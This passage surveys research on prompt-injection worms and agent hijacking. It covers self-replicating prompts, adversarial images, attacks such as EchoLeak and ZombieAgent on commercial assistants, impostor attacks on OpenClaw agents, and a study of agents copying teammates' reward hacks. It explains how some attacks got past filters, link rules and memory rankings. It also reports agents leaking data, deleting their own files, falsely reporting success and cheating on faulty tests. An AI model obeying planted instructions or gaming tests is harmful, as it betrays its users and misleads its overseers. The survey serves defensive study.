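When all agents could read the full message history, the self-replicating prompt usually did better than the simpler injection at spreading scams, malicious links and false content. Its success rate was 14% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. For data theft, though, the simpler injection did about 8% better on average when there were more than three agents, probably because copying the prompt gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

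In other tests, each agent saw only part of the history. The self-replicating prompt's success rate fell by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to copy it broke the chain. The simpler injection, however, rarely got past the second agent. People who write to each other through separate assistants are in a similar position, because each assistant sees only its own operator's mail. An attack can therefore spread far among them only if it includes an instruction to copy itself.

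GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, but often because it made mistakes. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o had ignored the self-replicating prompt in 66% of the failed attacks on it, and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, did nothing or produced an error. Lee and Tiwari concluded that a stronger model is better at recognising an attack but more dangerous once compromised, because it carries out the instructions more precisely. Gemini 1.5 Flash's better copying in the Morris II tests is consistent with this.

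They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent kept memories and retrieved the three that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. One agent started out infected, and the infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 rounds in a town of 10 and 6.3 rounds in a town of 20.

It spread this well only because the prompt also manipulated the memory system. A language model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10, and the prompt included an instruction to give it the top score. GPT-4o rated the prompt 10 with this instruction and 1.94 without it. Without the instruction, the infection died out after about three rounds because other memories crowded out the prompt. Morris II had a similar problem in large mailboxes, but here the attacker could solve it by including an instruction to the model that did the ranking.

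### Marking messages by origin

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple defence, LLM Tagging, in which the software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell the message from a user's request. On its own, this lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. That fits the later finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models judge the source of a text largely by its style.

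Other defences also did badly alone. Marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents, blocked every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then altered the prompt to neutralise the symbol, and 76% of attacks got through. Combining marking with tagging stopped them all. Tagging let through 3% when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and 16% when combined with a repetition of the request.

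The researchers tested these combinations only against prompts they had written by hand. Lee and Tiwari caution that automatically generated prompts can get past such defences, and marking on its own quickly lost its perfect score. Later work has relied more on the system's design for protection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four architectural defences cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% in a six-agent system.

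### An infectious image

In both Morris II and Prompt Infection, a language model has to write out the worm again at every hop and can make mistakes. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by putting the infection in an image file, which ordinary software copies exactly.

The simulated agents could view images as well as read text. Each had a personality, a short record of recent conversations and an album of up to ten images. In each round, the software paired the agents at random, and one asked the other a question. The agent asking the question also sent an image from its album. That image entered the other agent's album, replacing the oldest one if the album was full.

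Gu and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an ordinary picture, either very slightly across the whole image or only in a thin border. They wanted the retrieval system to always choose this picture, and both the agent asking the question and the agent answering it to produce a harmful sentence fixed in advance. They calculated the adjustments using 512 recorded conversation samples and the internals of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that ran the agents. An attacker can't do this calculation directly on a model whose internals are secret.

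In a group of 256 agents with one infected album, 94% had produced the harmful sentence by the 16th round and more than 99% by the 24th. More varied conversations slowed the spread only a little. Ordinary injections, whether typed or shown as words in an image, infected no agents. This is surprising given how well Prompt Infection worked, and may be because a small model like LLaVA-1.5 follows complicated instructions poorly.

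A short equation describes the spread. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in any round. Only half the agents ask questions in a round, so

change in c per round = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. Otherwise the infection dies out. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and passes it on at a rate of β/2 per round, so while the image is rare, each carrier produces an average of β/(2γ) new ones. This is the reproduction number, which must be greater than one for the infection to persist.

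Above the threshold, the time an outbreak needs grows only with the logarithm of the population. If every carrier passes on the image each time it asks a question and never loses the image, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In the largest simulation, the image infected almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues had placed the image in 1,024 albums at the start, although they present the result as an outbreak from a single agent. By their formula, starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds.

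The equation also gives defenders a target of lowering β or raising γ until β is no more than 2γ. Gu and colleagues found no practical way to reach it. Shrinking the albums from ten images to two made agents lose the infection sooner, but in one set of tests this only delayed 90% infection from about the 18th round to the 23rd. Flipping, resizing and compressing images didn't stop an attacker who had prepared for those changes. Using a mix of models didn't help much either. When half the agents ran on a different model, an image designed for both models still infected nearly all the agents.

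Some outbreaks failed when the researchers allowed only a very thin border. In these cases, the image often kept spreading, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. A monitor that checked only for bad behaviour would have missed these agents.

The simulation favored the attacker because every agent talked to a random partner in every round, and the agent asking the question always sent an image. People's assistants exchange files much less often, and mostly with the same few contacts, so β would be lower and infected agents would more often send the image to agents that already had it.

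### From test systems to real mailboxes

None of these experiments involved a public mail system. Cohen and colleagues built an assistant from published sample code and attacked it in the laboratory to avoid releasing a worm. They reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain, whose software they had used to build the assistant. All the worms described here were controlled demonstrations, which Matsuoka, in grading evidence about attacks on agents, separates from confirmed compromises of real systems.

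A person might also have stopped Morris II by reading the assistant's draft before it was sent. The prompt appeared in the email as a block of strange instructions, followed by a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could hide the prompt with invisible characters, but a reader would still see the private details. The first version of their paper called the worm "zero-click" because nobody has to open an attachment, but a worm that spreads through replies is fully zero-click only if the assistant sends them without review.

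The models are also old. Suppose a newer assistant obeyed a worm only 2% of the time. A worm that would infect 20 others from each mailbox if it were always obeyed would then infect 0.4 on average and die out. But an attacker would release a worm that had already worked on the target product, so its success rate could be far above the average in security tests.

Later researchers studied agent software already in use instead of purpose-built assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between several of these systems without any human action.

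## 2025: hijacked assistants in commercial products

During 2025, researchers hijacked assistants released by Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These were harder targets than the home-made assistant in the Morris II tests, because the researchers couldn't choose the model or switch off the vendor's filters. An attack's reach depended mainly on what the product could do. A browser agent with webmail access could write to the user's contacts, and even an assistant that could only read mail could leak it.

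### Browser agents that acted as the user

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer for the user. The researchers, from Columbia University and the University of Maryland, didn't know how the agent worked internally and used no machine learning to design their attacks.

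The attack starts when a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding a product. The agent searches the web and finds a post that the attacker has put on Reddit. The post directs the agent to a website the attacker runs, which contains the harmful instructions. Keeping the instructions off Reddit makes it less likely that moderators will notice and delete the post.

In the phishing test, the hostile site gave the agent an email-writing task and a finished draft. One version told the user's parent that the user's wallet and phone had been stolen, and asked the parent to send money to a friend's account on a payment app. The other asked for credit card details. The agent signed in to the user's Gmail account, looked for a contact named "Mom" and sent the message. Li and colleagues tried each version five times, and the attack succeeded in all ten trials. The email would have come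 from the child's real account, so SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks would not have flagged it.

With only ten trials, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The trials were also counted only from the point when the agent had reached the attacker's post, so they don't show how often an agent would find such a post by itself. Li and colleagues had to put the user's login details in the system prompt because Computer Use could not start with Gmail already open. MultiOn, a rival agent that worked inside the user's logged-in browser, would not have needed them, but it went offline before they could measure its success rate.

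In a related test, the agent gave away the user's credit card number in all ten trials when it reached the hostile site from a Reddit post, but refused every time when the researchers sent it straight there. The posts that worked best had no pictures and gave hardly any reason to visit the site. The agent's trust in Reddit seems to have extended to whatever Reddit linked to, much as employees in the Trend Micro case trusted a phishing email more after a colleague had forwarded it.

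Li and colleagues recommended that agents visit only approved sites and ask the user before opening a new one. Either measure could have stopped the attack at the link from Reddit. Anthropic's later models also resist planted instructions much better, as the 129 failed browser attacks on Opus 5 suggest.

Other browser agents had similar weaknesses. In *Mind the Web* (2025), researchers planted comments on web pages, then asked agents to summarise the pages. One agent, Do Browser, joined the attacker's video meeting because a comment claimed this would produce a better summary. It also sent Facebook login details that the browser had autofilled to an outside server.

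While testing its Atlas browser, OpenAI itself found an attack that made the browser's agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. To search for such attacks, OpenAI trained a language model to write injections. A simulator ran the agent against each injection and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outside attackers don't have. The attacking model used this record to improve its next attempt. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

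OpenAI gave no success rate for the resignation test. It designs its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but did not say whether the agent asked in this case. By 22 December 2025, it had given all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. It also advised people to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* called the letter hypothetical, which is fair in that OpenAI reported no customer whose agent had sent one.

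An attacker may also take over an agent's whole session instead of planting a single task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to do this in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's staff discovered two software flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked their use. They got past those protections by exploiting the flaws and hijacking the agent as well, which CyberScoop described as corrupting the context data that guides the agent's behaviour.

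The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. If one of those sites was a mail service, the attacker could presumably have written to the user's contacts, but OpenAI did not report that CAISI tried this. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. On 25 September 2025, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), confirmed that CAISI had worked with OpenAI to find security problems.

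In 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs found another way to gain the same kind of control. One successful phishing message could trick an employee into creating an invisible ChatGPT agent inside their organisation, which the attacker could control remotely. OpenAI has since fixed this flaw too, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*.

### Assistants that leaked what they had read

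In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a way to extract a user's mail and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending the user one email. Copilot could read this material, though it could not send email by itself. Aim called the attack EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker emails an employee, who doesn't need to open the message. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, the retrieval system adds the attacker's email to the context window along with internal documents. Instructions in the email make Copilot take the most sensitive details it can access and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address and the details in it to the attacker's server, while the employee sees at most what looks like a broken image.

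The attack had to get past three Microsoft defenses. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections, but it did not flag Aim's email, which was worded as a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in a less common notation. The program also loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams site, would fetch any address passed to it, so Aim sent the request through that site.

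The email also directed Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the employee had no clue that an outsider's message was involved.

According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, the attack could have exposed the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's files and mail, and details such as the user's name. Aim thought it very likely that any organisation using Copilot's default settings had been at risk. Some of that material would have come from outsiders. A contract that a client emails to a company can leak through the company's assistant, even if the client has never used one.

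Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the attack became public, so customers did not have to do anything. It told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began removing the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly gave companies ways to stop Copilot from using outside messages. The second measure is safer but less convenient, since many work questions concern outside mail. Matsuoka notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database.

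ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company watching its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

Both attacks began with an email. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attack could also begin with a calendar invitation. Nassi and Cohen had worked on Morris II, but this time the target was Google's live Gemini assistants. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

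An attacker who knows the victim's email address can send a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Gemini reads the title when the victim asks about upcoming meetings. Nassi and colleagues used this to make Gemini delete a calendar event, turn on a boiler and open the windows in a flat. On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps. In one test it opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting, and in another it sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. An email with instructions in its subject line made Gemini leak the subject of another email.

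Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain. Gemini consists of a central model and several specialised agents, and only the central model can start an agent, so the calendar agent cannot open a window by itself. But everything the calendar agent reports, including the planted title, goes into the central model's context. The title contained an instruction to act only after the user typed an everyday word such as "thanks". The user's message started a new turn in the conversation, in which the central model could start the agent that controls the home.

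Calendar settings affect who can launch the attack. Users can accept invitations from everyone or only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues note that someone who has corresponded with the victim before may count as known. The stricter setting would therefore block strangers but probably not an intruder using a contact's hijacked account.

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025. Before they published, Google added more requests for confirmation before risky actions, stricter checks on links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It then tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and variations on them. In its response, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", which understates the threat, since the researchers had recorded videos of the attacks working on Google's products.

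*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides attacks on assistants into stages, notes that the infection in the Zoom attack lasted only as long as Gemini kept retrieving the calendar event. The attacker also had no channel for sending new orders.

Nassi and colleagues included a worm among their 14 scenarios, but described it only as an extension of the email theft. Gemini would send the addresses of people in the victim's mail to the attacker's server, and those people would then receive emails containing the same planted instructions. Using their own scoring system, the researchers rated the risk to users as critical, falling to medium if Google adopted a full set of defences.

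### ZombieAgent and the addresses in the inbox

The security firm Radware built something very close to that worm for ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the user asks ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, it reads the inbox, finds the email and follows the instructions, which can include collecting recent email addresses and sending them to the attacker.

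OpenAI had responded to earlier attacks by forbidding ChatGPT to add anything to a URL it had been given. Radware got around this rule by supplying a ready-made URL for every letter and digit. ChatGPT then spelled out the stolen addresses by opening these URLs one after another, without altering any of them.

Radware also made the infection persistent. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by not letting ChatGPT use its memory after it had used a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected service afterwards. If a user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT, the file could plant a rule in memory to look up a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions each time the user wrote something. The attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email, which was not possible in the Gemini attack. In another test,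 Radware altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

Radware described stealing addresses as a way for the attack to spread. But ChatGPT only collects the addresses, and the attacker's server sends the next round of emails, as SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms. The attack can still loosely count as a worm because the server works automatically. However, it differs from Melissa and Morris II in ways that matter to the people who receive the emails.

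Melissa's victims received email from the account of somebody they knew. ZombieAgent's next victims would receive email from the attacker's server. If that server put the first victim's address in the From line, DMARC could expose the forgery. People would have less reason to trust the message, and spam filters would be more likely to block it. The sender matters less if the message reaches the inbox and ChatGPT reads it, since the instructions might work whoever sent them. The worm would also depend on one or a few servers, which a hosting company could shut down.

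Stealing addresses one letter at a time is slow. At 20 characters per address, stealing 50 addresses, as many as Melissa used from each address book, takes about 1,000 page visits. If one in 20 of those contacts has connected ChatGPT to a mailbox, half the emails get past the spam filter, and ChatGPT always follows the instructions in them, the reproduction number is 50 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.25, just enough for the worm to grow. These shares are invented. Radware did not report how many new victims each infection produced or whether the attack ever passed through several users in a row. Its timeline mentions a 100% success rate for an improved version but doesn't give the number of trials.

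Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. That should stop the spelling trick, because the attacker's made-up pages would not be in the index. Pascal Geenens of Radware told Ars Technica that such guardrails are "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". ZombieAgent supports his point, since it got around the rule that had stopped ShadowLeak.

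### Salesloft Drift: spread through access rights

All these attacks were tests, but in August 2025 criminals used an AI product to get into many companies' systems at once, without deceiving the AI.

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, had more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Drift needs access to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift stores an access token for each connection a company approves, so its systems held tokens for many companies.

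The thieves started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They had access to it between March and June 2025 and used it to download material and add a guest user. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens there, according to The Record. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

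Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 9 August they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, stressed that the thieves could reach only the Workspace accounts connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

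Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number is probably between the two.

The Drift theft spread through access that each company had already granted to Drift, so the thieves didn't have to persuade anyone there. By contrast, lateral phishing fails if the recipient doubts the message, and prompt injection fails if the model doesn't follow the planted instructions. Salesforce checked that the token was valid but couldn't tell who was using it, just as DMARC can confirm an email's domain but not who sent it.

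Stolen tokens can compromise far more companies than planted text can. If a model obeys planted text 2% of the time, an email to 700 companies will succeed at about 14 of them, while stolen tokens work at every company where they are still valid. The attack also didn't have to spread from one victim to the next, because one supplier connected the thieves directly to all of its customers.

Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl". Attackers who use access that a company has already granted often go unnoticed because they don't need malicious software or extra privileges. The Drift thieves deleted some traces of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived.

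This kind of spread also needs a different response, since better-trained models and more suspicious employees would not have helped. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which cut off the known route into every customer's Salesforce data at once. Google cancelled the tokens for Drift's email connection after confirming on 28 August that the thieves had used them. Salesforce also blocked Drift from connecting to its services. Companies still had to replace any passwords and keys in the stolen data, because these would keep working after the tokens were cancelled.

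Google warned that some of those passwords and keys could let the thieves into the systems of a victim's clients or partners. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, some affected companies believed that the thieves wanted customers' contact details and support records for later attacks. Persuasion would matter again in those attacks, because someone who knows about a customer's open support request can write a very convincing email about it.

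The theft did not involve the chatbot's language model, and any product with as many connections would have worked just as well for the thieves. But AI assistants are useful largely because of their connections, so their makers are likely to hold many such tokens.

### Sending, theft and real harm

The cases differ in how much they reveal about the danger to an operator's contacts.

| Group | Case | How the attacker got in | What it meant for people outside |
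|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated sending | Anthropic's Computer Use | Reddit post linking to a hostile site | Phishing email to a contact |
| Demonstrated sending | OpenAI's Atlas | Email in the user's inbox | Resignation letter to the chief executive |
| Demonstrated control, no sending reported | ChatGPT Agent | Agent hijacking plus two software flaws | Attacker could pose as the user on logged-in sites |
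| Demonstrated theft | EchoLeak in Copilot | Email | Contacts' messages and files could leak |
| Demonstrated theft | Gemini | Calendar invitation or email | Meeting titles and an email subject leaked |
| Demonstrated theft | ZombieAgent in ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Attacker could write to stolen addresses |
| Real harm | Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | Thieves copied companies' customer records |

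Only the first two cases show a hijacked agent messaging someone the user knew, and neither message contained instructions that would infect the recipient's agent. The one case with real victims did not involve a hijacked agent. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, but ZombieAgent remained unfixed for almost three months after Radware reported it, and EchoLeak remained unfixed for about four months after Aim reported it. None of the vendors reported criminal use of the flaws researchers found.

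The theft cases went no further partly because the products' abilities were limited. Copilot could not send email by itself, and Radware needed its own server to spread ZombieAgent. ChatGPT can now send email, which weakens that protection. OpenAI's fix for ZombieAgent limits which links ChatGPT will open, but an attack that used the send function would not need a link.

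## How trust between agents differs from trust between people

A message from a hijacked agent harms a contact only if the contact acts on it. A person can weigh the message against years of dealings with the sender, while an agent usually has only the message's text and whatever its software can look up.

### What a person and an agent go by

A client who has paid into the accountant's old bank account for ten years may find the email about a new account odd. The client's agent has that history only if the software puts old emails or payments into its context window, and it may not search for them unless something prompts it to.

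An agent can even lose its history with someone when the conversation moves to a new channel. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email and chat accounts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's messaging apps, files and tools, and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. One researcher changed the display name on a Discord chat account to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused this researcher's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation. It accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and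 configuration files, and handed over administrative access.

People associate a colleague's name with a voice and a shared past, but to a model the name may be only more text, unless the software attaches an identifier that the sender can't change and the agent checks it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would work on Discord but not on services that have no such ID. People also rely on names, as the Indiana students did when they gave their passwords to someone posing as a friend.

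Some of the agents obeyed strangers who made no claim to be the owner. Two carried out most of a stranger's requests as long as nothing looked harmful. When a stranger made up a deadline to pressure another agent, it handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the stranger. One agent refused to reveal the Social Security number in an email but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for that instead. The agents seem to have considered how a request looked more than whether the person was entitled to make it. These case studies show that such failures happen, but not how often.

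Somebody reading an email may also sense that it doesn't sound like the colleague named as its sender, or wonder why he is asking for passwords at nine in the evening. *Phishing for Lobsters* (June 2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes what an agent did with such an email. Varonis had an OpenClaw agent watch a Gmail inbox full of invented business mail, and ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Posing as a team lead named Dan, the sender wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins. It did this even when its configuration included an instruction to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

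The same agent resisted a more technical attack. Varonis registered a malicious Google app disguised as a timesheet service and asked the agent to grant it access through Google's real sign-in process. The agent found the address Google would send it to after sign-in, visited the site, judged it suspicious and did not grant access. Varonis gave the agent only partial credit because visiting a phishing site is itself risky.

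One explanation is that the consent request contained something the agent could examine, while judging Dan's email required knowledge of Dan. But Dan's email also contained a plain clue, the outside address, and the agent didn't act on it. Varonis blames the supposed emergency, but that can't be the full explanation either, because a relaxed request for the week's customer list, for a presentation, also yielded the details of 247 business customers. Varonis doesn't say how many times it ran each test.

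A person can check a suspicious email by telephone, but an agent can use only the channels its operator has connected. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly disbelieved him, but they sought confirmation on Discord, where the owner confirmed his identity. A thief who had really taken over the account would have given the same answer, just as some lateral phishers in 2018 reassured people who wrote back to them.

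Fear of losing a job can make an employee careful about sending money to a fraudster, whereas any caution an agent has comes from its training and the limits its software sets. Fear can also help the attacker, as when the West Point cadets followed a link because a colonel seemed to have sent it. Agents can give in to social pressure in a similar way. After one of Shapira and colleagues' agents published researchers' names without permission, a researcher rejected each of its apologies as insufficient. The agent then deleted the names from its memory, disclosed what it had removed and agreed to leave the server, staying only when its owner stepped in.

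### Flat trust and shared weaknesses

Much of this comes from flat trust, a model's tendency to give similar weight to all text in its context window, whoever wrote it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a worm for OpenClaw agents, states that the model does not distinguish tokens by provenance. The software may reliably identify which account sent a message, but the model receives that information only as a few more words beside the message.

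Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text that a tool returns, so models do not trust all text equally. Newer models score better against injections, which suggests that this training helps. However, a model has to infer priority from text that an attacker can imitate, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found when they put text in the style of a model's own reasoning under a user's label. An owner's name in the system prompt has the same limitation because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, it only declares who the owner is, and the model cannot verify it.

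Flat trust also lets a stranger's words gain authority over time. One researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added special days on which agents had to behave in particular ways. The agent followed the new rules, trying to talk other agents into shutting down and, when asked to enforce a list of bans, removing people from the server. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked. A person might have remembered who kept changing the rules, but this agent reached them through its memory, where it also looked for its own rules.

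Many agents run on the same model, so their mistakes are less independent than people's. A phishing email that deceives one employee may fail with the next, who is more suspicious or less busy. But a text that works on one accountant's agent will probably work on many others with the same weights. An attacker can also test different wordings on a private copy of the model first, without alerting anyone.

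The same problem makes a second opinion less valuable. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one malicious message in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 100. If they always make the same mistakes, one in ten will still get past both. The two agents that asked the Discord account to vouch for itself both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They compared their findings, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation, even though both checks had the same flaw.

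Copies don't always act alike, though. The same two agents were separately asked to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they later read each other's summaries, the agent that had refused warned the other that the researcher was trying the same thing on both, and they agreed on a stricter policy. Differences in their conversations, or randomness in how a model generates text, can make copies' behavior less correlated. Using several companies' models should reduce the correlation further, but many weaknesses are common to all of them.

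### Requests from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's caution depends on where a request comes from. The researchers tried to get 18 models to run a command that would install malware and give an attacker remote control of a computer. In one setup, a user typed the request. In another, the agent retrieved a document containing the command in tiny white text. In a third, one agent read such a document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it on the computer.

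Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) ran the malware at least once for the user, 15 (83.3%) because of the document, and all 18 for the other agent. But a model counted as vulnerable after a single success, and the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each. The number of prompts that worked on each model is more informative. The table gives that number for six of the models, along with the average for all 18.

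| Model | Request from a user | Request in a retrieved document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

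On average, models obeyed another agent only modestly more often than they obeyed the user. Some models obeyed almost every request regardless of its source, so their compliance could hardly increase. The most cautious models changed most. Llama 4 never ran the malware when the instruction came from a user or a document, but it did with four of the six prompts when the instruction came from another agent.

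Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That may be true, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The prompts from the user and the document included pushy wording, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew, while the first agent passed on only the command. The second agent therefore saw less that might look suspicious. Its system prompt also told it to expect requests from other agents. A cleaner test would send the same words twice, once as a user's request and once as an agent's.

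The result is bad for the operator under either explanation. An agent that could not run commands read the suspicious text, which never reached the agent that could. A team of agents can therefore be less careful than any of its members would be alone.

Limiting the second agent's tools helped in some cases. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only to check whether a computer was reachable over the network. When another agent sent the request, all three extracted the computer's address and ignored the malicious part. But when the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack worked on all three.

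A false report can do as much damage as a false request. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three free software packages for building teams of agents. In most set-ups, a coordinating agent assigns the work and uses the other agents' reports to decide what to do next. The researchers made a web page that sent the team to a file containing a fake error message that the file could only be read by running it as a program. The agent that opened the file reported the error accurately, and the coordinator had another agent run the file.

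Triedman and colleagues tested an attack that imitates a status report from another agent on the team, which gives the coordinator no obvious order to refuse. It hijacked the teams in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the set-up, while three older injection texts succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user asked for it directly, but teams running on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of the hijacking trials. Triedman and colleagues present the attack as distinct from prompt injection, though it is still an injection under a broad definition.

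Warnings, however, sometimes failed to get through. In several runs, the programming agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may notice more, but a coordinator still has to rely on reports from agents that have read a stranger's text.

### Learning from a teammate's cheating

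Agents can also pick up bad behaviour without any request. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and, unlike the studies of hijacked agents, no attacker. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade this, and an honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code and fail. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work that labelled each piece as accepted or rejected.

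Among the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The tendency varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the cheat from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the cheat also gives them a method, since every honest solution had failed.

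Whether agents copied a cheat depended much more on who had actually written it than on who they were told had written it. When Vaid showed agents working alone a cheat from an unnamed source, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and adding that it came from an accepted teammate made no difference. In another comparison, though, all 84 agents copied a cheat labelled as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied it when it was labelled as their own earlier attempt. The actual author made a larger difference, with agents copying cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

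Good advice spread too. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

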